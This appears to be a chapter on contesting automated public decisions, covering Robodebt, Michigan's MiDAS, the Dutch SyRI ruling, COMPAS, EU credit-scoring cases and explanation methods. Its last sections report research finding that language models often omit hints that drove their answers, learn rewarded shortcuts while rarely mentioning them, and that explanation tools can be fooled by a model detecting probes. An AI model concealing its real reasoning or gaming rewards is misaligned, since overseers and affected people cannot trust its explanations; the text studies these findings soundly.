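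The officials probably do more harm overall than the model, even though fewer of their wrongful refusals stand. Their appeals reverse 6,000 wrongful refusals, but the people affected may have missed rent while they waited. If a refusal that stands counts as one unit of harm, and a refusal later reversed counts as a fraction *h* of a unit, the officials cause 2,000 + 6,000*h* units and the model causes 2,500 + 500*h*. The two are equal when *h* is one eleventh, so the model does less harm, even with its poor appeals, if a temporary refusal does more than about 9 percent of the harm of a permanent one. That is quite likely when delays last several months.

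The agency need not choose between these two columns either. Beckman and colleagues would accept an opaque model for first decisions if the decision to introduce it is itself public and based on reasons, and if the bodies that hear appeals don't use such models. Suppose a human tribunal ignores the model's output and decides each disputed claim afresh from the payslips. If it corrected 75 percent of the model's errors, as it did with the officials', only 750 errors would stand. Danaher's objection doesn't apply to this kind of review, because the tribunal doesn't need to understand the model. The tribunal may correct a smaller share in practice, since people who don't know why they lost are less likely to appeal. This review also works only where the tribunal can establish the facts for itself, as it can with a claimant's earnings last year but not with whether a prisoner will reoffend.

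A pure proceduralist would say that this arithmetic, however it comes out, does not measure legitimacy. Some of the 97,000 people whose cases the model decided correctly were refused, and without reasons they can't tell whether their refusal was correct or one of the model's 3,000 errors. She would object to the model on their behalf even if it left no errors. She would also want to know whether the officials' letters gave the reasons they actually acted on, because a 75 percent correction rate doesn't establish that. Danaher thinks pure versions of either theory lead to odd conclusions, and pure proceduralism does have a hard consequence. If an opaque model left 100 errors standing and the officials still left 2,000, she would have to tell those 2,000 people that the procedure that got their cases wrong was the legitimate one.

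## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the right to contest a decision

Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that came to be called Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated system to demand that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits. Many of them owed nothing. The scheme is a useful test of contestability because people had the right to challenge these decisions the whole time. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against the system's method, but the government kept using it.

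### How the system calculated a debt

Under Australian law, the benefit a person is due depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight, but employers report pay to the tax office by the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had for years compared its own records with the tax office's. The overview of a later royal commission report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the process. Officials picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients, and asked employers for details if the figures still didn't match.

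Robodebt turned a mismatch from a reason to investigate into grounds for a debt:

1. The system compared the pay an employer had reported with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, it sent her a letter telling her to go online and explain.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had given. That period could be the whole financial year.
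4. It recalculated her benefit for each fortnight, treated any excess as an overpayment, added a penalty of 10 percent, and started recovering the money.

Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, then spends 13 fortnights unemployed and on benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. In a simplified version of the benefit, she would receive A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

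| | Actual income | Benefit due | Averaged income | Benefit due on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$100 |
| Each fortnight out of work | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$100 |

She correctly received 13 payments of A$500, or A$6,500. On the averaged figures she was due only A$1,300 for those fortnights, so the system would claim back A$5,200 and add a penalty of A$520. If she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method therefore gave wrong results for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need a benefit between jobs.

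The recipient could avoid the debt by proving what she had earned, sometimes as much as five years earlier. But the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department had legal powers to get payroll records from employers, and its officers had used them before Robodebt. The scheme shifted the work of finding evidence to recipients, who were the least able to do it. This also made the scheme cheap enough to run on a huge scale, with 866,857 possible overpayments to pursue from the first three financial years alone.

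### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

Many people never learned that they had anything to dispute. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Some recipients confirmed the employer's annual figure online because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would divide it by the number of fortnights and produce a false debt.

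A person who objected could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. Recovery didn't always stop during a review. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes evidence to an inquiry about a woman with a brain injury who kept getting repayment demands while the tribunal reviewed her case. Centrelink eventually explained that a computer was making the calls and that staff couldn't override it.

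The tribunal itself did rather well. Emilios Kyrou, the judge who then led it, reviewed its record in a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Between 2016 and 2022, its members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it specific legal questions, but it did not attend, and its written submissions didn't address whether averaging was lawful.

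Carney's ruling should have seriously threatened the scheme, but the tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the decisions. The department could have appealed to the second tier, whose decisions are usually public, but never did. According to Kyrou, the department's lawyers found no legal error to appeal against. One recommendation against appealing, in May 2018, also gave the reason that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department accepted each defeat but kept averaging other people's income, on the ground that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In later cases, it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision. The official in charge of internal reviews told the royal commission that she had never read a 2017 tribunal ruling that robodebts were legally unenforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt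 ruling*, 2023).

Each successful appeal therefore cancelled one debt and left the method unchanged. SBS puts the total at about 794,000 debts, so the tribunal made fewer than one decision on averaging for every thousand debts, or about 545 in all. Some people must have won at an earlier stage, but those wins were even less visible. The few who reached a hearing could still contest their debts, but their appeals did little to check the scheme because the tribunal had no way to make the department change its method. Pettit's contestatory democracy requires government to respond to challenges, and cancelling the challenger's debt is a very limited response.

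Other checks failed because officials hid what they knew. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 said that new legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The royal commission thought a bill to authorise averaging would certainly have met opposition in Parliament. By avoiding a bill, officials took away the public's best chance to contest the scheme before anyone lost money.

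The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017, after months of bad press. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled him during the inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman determined that the system was operating lawfully, and the department, which had paused it for improvements, resumed. The inquiry was a lost opportunity to stop the scheme early. The department carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 from then on, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), so roughly four out of five came after the public criticism.

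Court action ended the practice, but only on the second attempt. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged the method on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department obtained her payroll data and reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, had also lost part of a tax refund. The government conceded her case, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt invalid with the consent of both sides, the same legal conclusion Carney had reached two years and eight months earlier. That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

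### Compensation, blame and reform

In 2020 the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, according to the royal commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. *Accountability and justice*, the report of an earlier inquiry, gave slightly different totals, estimating A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving debts.

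The government settled a class action in 2020, but claimants reopened the matter after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, although ministers had expected the whole budget package to save A$1.7 billion. Litigation over the fees continues, and the funder had appealed by August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). The government also plans to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

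Few people were held accountable, and it took years. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and one other official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled officers at Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal trial.

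Some of the reforms address the right problem. Parliament has replaced the tribunal, and the new one must publish decisions that have significant implications for law or policy. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about systemic faults found in its cases. A senior panel can issue guidance that most other members have to consider. Kyrou believes these powers together would have stopped Robodebt, perhaps as early as March 2017. But he accepts that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle, as it had effectively done with Masterton.

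The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also wanted public bodies to tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, give a clear route to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government accepted this in 2023 and promised a legal framework. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), it had not said when it would publish a draft by September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. Her bill would require notice, an explanation and a guaranteed right to ask for review.

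### Michigan's fraud system and a Dutch court

Michigan used a similar method before Australia did. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. MiDAS spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose own reports didn't match, giving them ten days to answer. Many never saw the questions, which the agency had posted to online accounts they no longer used, and the system then recorded them as having committed fraud. They could owe the disputed amount plus a penalty of four times that amount.

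The state later checked 22,427 of these fully automated findings and reversed about 93 percent. A wider review found error rates of 85 percent among some 40,000 automated findings and 44 percent among another 22,600 in which an employee had some part. Human involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, and a process that gets 44 percent of its fraud findings wrong is still terrible. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing the state began when it took someone's money, not when it sent the notice. In 2022 the court held that victims could seek damages under the state constitution for being denied due process. The state settled for US$20 million.

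In Australia and Michigan, courts intervened only after people had been harmed. In the Netherlands, opponents of a system called SyRI won a court case in which they argued that nobody could check it. SyRI linked records from several public bodies to flag people at higher risk of benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because, it said, fraudsters would adapt. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the law too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. People were not automatically told that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly contest it.

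The Dutch court could rule against SyRI without finding that it had made mistakes. Australian claimants had to show that particular debts were wrong, so the department could end each case by cancelling the debt. A challenge to secrecy is harder to end this way, because correcting one person's file doesn't make the system any easier to check.

### Citron's technological due process

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron described most of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008), years before Robodebt. She notes that American law requires an agency to give people notice and a hearing when it decides their individual cases, and usually to publish a draft and take comments when it makes a general rule. Automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, and can fall outside both sets of safeguards. When programmers translate a policy into code, they can change it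 without anyone voting on the change or even noticing. Citron reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system.

She proposes changes to how agencies decide individual cases and how they make rules. For individual cases, a system should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that people can see from the notice what to dispute. Hearing officers should learn that people tend to trust computers too much, and should explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output. For rules, agencies should publish their code, test it regularly, and not automate policies that should have gone through public comment first. People should continue to make decisions that call for discretion.

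Citron also argues that courts should spread the cost of a safeguard across everyone it would protect. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court balances what the person stands to lose, how much an extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what the procedure would cost the government. Paying an expert A$200,000 to inspect software would be hard to justify for one claimant's A$3,000 debt, but if the same fault affects 100,000 claimants, the inspection costs A$2 each. This argument applies well to Robodebt because every averaged debt depended on the same faulty assumption.

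Her audit trail would have helped Australians, because a letter showing A$1,000 of income for a fortnight when the recipient was unemployed would have exposed the error immediately. The hearing reforms would have helped less, because most tribunal members had already recognised that the computer's answer was wrong, and the department ignored them.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

Legislators often respond to automation by requiring a person to review or approve the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that they fail because people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, and because the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. The vendor and the agency can then blame the reviewer for what goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show that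 a system suits the task and that experiments support their oversight plan, and then to submit this case for public approval before they adopt the system.

Psychologists have documented the first problem for decades. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simple flight simulator and gave some a computer that was usually right about which events needed a response. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court and whether borrowers would default. Seeing an algorithm's prediction made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone and couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong.

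Neither group consisted of officials, and studies closer to government have had more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert giving the same advice. In one experiment with ordinary citizens, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The call workers overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family from the call and administrative records, so they did not have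 to find the fault in the score itself.

Language models may make the reviewer's job harder because they supply an argument along with an answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate a model's answers are, and that longer explanations make them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model and planted errors in half of the cases for one group. That group scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for doctors who saw only sound advice, even though all of the doctors had taken a course on using AI critically. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but a benefits reviewer who has to read many persuasive case summaries and meet a daily quota is unlikely to do better.

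A reviewer who spots an error must also be allowed to correct it. Australia currently uses an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to set the level of home care for older people. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, reports that the tool often underestimates what people need and that assessors are not allowed to change a wrong result, according to Tin Tức. An older person can therefore meet a human assessor and still be unable to contest the result, at least at that stage.

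A human reviewer can restore contestability if they have their own evidence, time to examine it, and the power to change the outcome. Carney had all three, and his decision shows that these conditions protect the person whose case is under review, but that another mechanism is needed to apply the ruling to everyone else with the same problem.

### Whether Robodebt was about AI

A sceptic could say that Robodebt has nothing to do with artificial intelligence, because its calculation was simple division. On this view, the fault was an unlawful rule, and clerks applying it with calculators would have produced the same false debts. If so, the remedy is to obey the law, and we can learn little about machine learning from the case.

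Much of this is right. Danaher's complaint about opacity doesn't fit Robodebt, since any taxpayer could have understood averaging if the department had explained it. The scheme also doesn't test whether a machine's good decisions can be illegitimate, because Robodebt's decisions were bad and an instrumentalist would condemn them too. But automation let the department act on a weak presumption against hundreds of thousands of people without any official having to believe it in a particular case. Using clerks would have been expensive, which is why the department had previously reviewed only about 20,000 files a year. Clerks might also have noticed that a woman with no job in March was unlikely to have earned A$1,000 in a fortnight that month. Some of Centrelink's staff did object, and the commission found that their warnings had no effect on the people in charge.

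Learned models can create the same problem. An agency can treat a model's flag as proof unless the claimant disproves it, just as the Australian agency did with averaged income. It can settle with the few claimants who contest its decisions and keep using the model on everyone else. Publishing rulings, compelling agencies to attend hearings, and putting the burden of proof back on the agency would help whether it uses an average or a model. The Dutch judges did not need to settle whether SyRI used AI. The two sides disagreed about how sophisticated it was, and the court could not tell who was right because the government would not show it the model.

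The remedy that eventually ended Robodebt would work less well against a learned model. Carney's reasoning applied to every averaged debt, so one public ruling could have ended the scheme, but a learned model may have no single rule to strike down. If a model wrongly assigned debts to 4 percent of people with steady jobs and 12 percent of casual workers, a tribunal that corrected one casual worker's debt would learn that the model makes mistakes, but not that it makes more of them for casual workers. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, someone would need to examine roughly 180 randomly chosen cases from each group, and people who appeal are not a random sample. The developers might also retrain the model before the cases reached a hearing.

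A person could still use payslips to disprove an AI model's estimate of her earnings, as people did with Robodebt's income averaging. Payslips would not help her contest being selected for investigation, because the selection may not rest on any statement about her that she could disprove. She would need to know how the model selected her, or have an auditor with access to everyone's results. The royal commission recommended such an auditor, and the government accepted the recommendation in 2023.

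## Secret risk scores and the duty to give reasons

Once Australians learned how Robodebt worked, they could say what was wrong with it. A person whom an algorithm has rated as a risk may never learn how the rating was calculated, because the company that sells the algorithm often treats the method as a trade secret. Courts in the United States and Europe have disagreed about how much of that secrecy people have to accept.

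### The score in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with a risk assessment attached from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate him from one to ten on three kinds of risk: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three.

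The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

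Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could see the scores, along with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). But Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the answers to produce the scores. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't know either, and didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

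Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) left this dispute unresolved and held that taking sex into account makes the tool more accurate. The court had general evidence that men reoffend more often than women, but this doesn't show that COMPAS adjusted for this difference correctly.

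All seven justices ruled against Loomis. They reasoned that he could check the 21 answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. They also limited what judges may do with a score. A judge may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, may not treat it as the determinative factor in whether he can live safely under supervision, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings: the method is secret, the scores describe groups and not individuals, some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. (Its developer has said the same, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*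 (2016).)

These warnings give judges little guidance. A judge who reads that a score of eight may be too high for a black defendant can't tell whether it should be seven or three.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence largely because the trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court accepted this and found that he had given the score little or no weight. If that is true, one of the reasons he gave Loomis for refusing probation made no difference. Otherwise, the score helped him decide to send Loomis to prison, a use that the new limits seem to forbid. Any judge can offer the same assurance afterwards, and a defendant cannot test it.

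Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without comment. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they consider a score. The majority's approach greatly weakened Loomis's ability to contest his score, because he could dispute whether police had arrested him 12 times but not how much 12 arrests should count.

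### When a score is already a decision

In the leading European cases, courts faced the same conflict between a company's secret and a person's claim to reasons. However, those cases concern private companies' credit decisions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not govern criminal sentencing.

In Germany, a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

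Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or they explicitly consent. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it made no such decision, but a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court said that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

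Loomis lost partly because his score had supposedly not been decisive, and OQ won because hers was. If a bank's staff actually weigh the score against other evidence, so that it influences the decision without determining it, the bank may fall outside the SCHUFA ruling. Its customers may then be unable to use this part of the GDPR to find out how the score works.

In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that the explanation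 was false, since the actual profiling had led to the opposite result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the firm's account, CK needed the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead required the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The firm can't refuse because the system is complicated, and it can't satisfy the duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

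The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must give the reasons that produced the result. But an explanation that is easy to understand is often hard to check. CK could have run a formula on her own data and found that it gave the wrong answer, but she cannot test a paragraph of plain German in this way.

The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. Independent review of the information partly meets the publicity requirement that people be able to tell whether power is being exercised properly. The Wisconsin justices never looked inside COMPAS.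 A European judge who examines a system will still need to understand it, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert. The national court also decides the final outcome, because the CJEU interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

### What Article 86 adds

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used for credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts. The annex also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and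 meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help people whom the SCHUFA ruling may leave out, because a human who weighs a score among other evidence still bases the decision partly on it.

The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The organisation that uses the system has to give the explanation, not the company that built it, so a bank may again have to explain a score that it doesn't understand.

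It isn't entirely clear when the right takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the obligations for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendment as postponing the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. A bank could therefore reply that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027. Applicants can count on the right only from that date.

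### Why people are owed reasons

These laws entitle people to explanations but contain little justification for doing so. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for the entitlement in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starting from what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those who make decisions about her, and to further them within an institution.

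People need explanations both before and after a decision. An applicant who knows the rules beforehand can plan around them, for example by paying off a credit card before she asks for a mortgage. Afterwards, an explanation lets her check whether the bank applied its rules correctly and whether the rules are fair, and hold somebody to account if not. People can't easily avoid banks, employers and welfare offices, and these institutions' decisions can shape a person's whole life. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people's interest in explanations is strong enough to support a right to them.

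One could object that most people would do better with a good auditor than with an explanation, because they are busy and may not understand it, and because a lender that reveals too much will attract applicants who game the system. In some cases, an explanation also does little to help people plan. COMPAS based Loomis's scores largely on his criminal history, which he couldn't change, but he still needed to know the weights to argue that the scores were wrong. An auditor can discover that a lender treats a whole group badly, but she doesn't know that the missed payment in one woman's file belongs to somebody else with the same name. That woman can't object unless she knows that the payment counted against her.

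### Several correct explanations of one refusal

Computer scientists have developed two main ways to explain a model's output without publishing the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the person's data that would have produced a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it as a legal remedy in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), and the CJEU suggested this kind of explanation for CK. Feature attribution assigns each fact that went into the result a share of the credit or blame for it.

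Suppose a lender gives an applicant 20 points for every €1,000 of monthly income, takes away 10 for each missed payment, and adds 2 for each year at their current address. It lends to anyone with at least 50 points. Ana earns €2,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for three years, so she gets 40 − 10 + 6 = 36 points, and the lender refuses her.

She would have got the loan if she had earned €2,700, if she had lived at her address for ten years, or if she had lived there for five years and had no missed payment. All three counterfactuals are correct, and a lender that is required to send only one can choose which. Suppose it tells her to earn €700 more. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she won't learn from the letter that it took 10 points off her score, or that she would need to earn only €200 more once the error was corrected.

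Feature attribution would at least include the missed payment, but it needs a baseline to compare Ana with. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,200, has 0.5 missed payments and has spent nine years at the same address, which gives 57 points. The average successful applicant earns €3,000, has 0.2 missed payments and has spent ten years at the same address, which gives 78.

| | Ana's points | Compared with all applicants | Compared with successful applicants |
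|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | −4 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| Years at address | +6 | −12 | −14 |
| Total | 36 | −21 | −42 |

Ana's recent move hurt her application most when she is compared with all applicants, but her income did when the comparison is only with successful ones. Both explanations are correct, and the lender could defend either one to a regulator.

Scores from real models are harder to divide among the facts behind them, because one fact's effect can depend on another. Suppose a model deducts 10 points only if someone has both missed a payment and moved recently. SHAP, a popular attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, averages the effect of adding each fact over every possible order. Whichever fact is added first has no effect and the second deducts 10 points, so each gets a share of 5. But a counterfactual explanation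 would give 10 for each fact, because removing either one restores all the points. A claimant who gets one number may not know whether it is a fact's share of the deduction or how much the score would change without that fact.

A company can also exploit these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues used data on defendants whom COMPAS had scored to build a classifier that made decisions based on race. The explanation methods feed a model many artificial variations of a person's data, so the researchers designed their classifier to detect these inputs and classify them without using race. The explanations then pointed to irrelevant features and hid the role of race.

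Even an honest and complete explanation may fail to justify the decision. Perhaps Ana moved because her landlord sold the flat. The lender can truthfully tell her that seven more years at her current address would have got her the loan, but that doesn't explain why her landlord's decision should count against her. The lender might answer that people who have moved recently default more often. German law requires a similar justification, in that the data behind a credit score must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction by a recognised statistical method. This gives the lender a reason to use the data, but whether Ana ought to accept that reason depends on what else her address is a proxy for, and on whether a lender may judge her by the behaviour of other people who moved. No explanation method can answer those questions, because they concern the lender's rule rather than the model.

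### Models that write their own reasons

Language models seem to avoid the problem because they can explain a decision in ordinary sentences. A public body could have one assess a claim and draft the decision letter. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers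 read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

Unlike those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 were trained to reason at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested both in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer or a note suggesting that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and R1 in 39 percent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint, so readers can't treat detail as a sign of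 honesty.

The researchers also trained models in settings with a planted shortcut that earned the reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99 percent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

A good objection to these experiments is that a model can use a simple hint without any written reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints more complicated in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), so that models had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI also reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. So a chain of thought is probably better evidence about a long calculation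 than about a quick judgement. This limits its use to claimants, because the influences they most need to know about, such as a foreign surname or a postcode in a poor area, require no calculation.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be more candid, but outsiders are losing the means to check. By 2026, many companies were encrypting their models' reasoning or showing only a summary. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) reports a finding by Panfilov and colleagues from the same year that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning.

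In a study published in September 2026, Henselmans and colleagues tested whether a model's reasons hold up under questioning, not whether they caused its answer. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer and collected both the reasoning before each verdict and the justification written for the reader. For each text, an AI judge identified the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the model the standard critical questions for that type. Two AI judges then scored the model's defence on whether its claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion.

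The models did rather well, failing at least one criterion in 18.2 percent of the scored defences. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of the failures. The models' claims were almost never irrelevant or implausible. Defences usually failed because the model had hedged under questioning until its claims no longer supported the verdict. Models contradicted themselves outright in about 2 percent of the defences.

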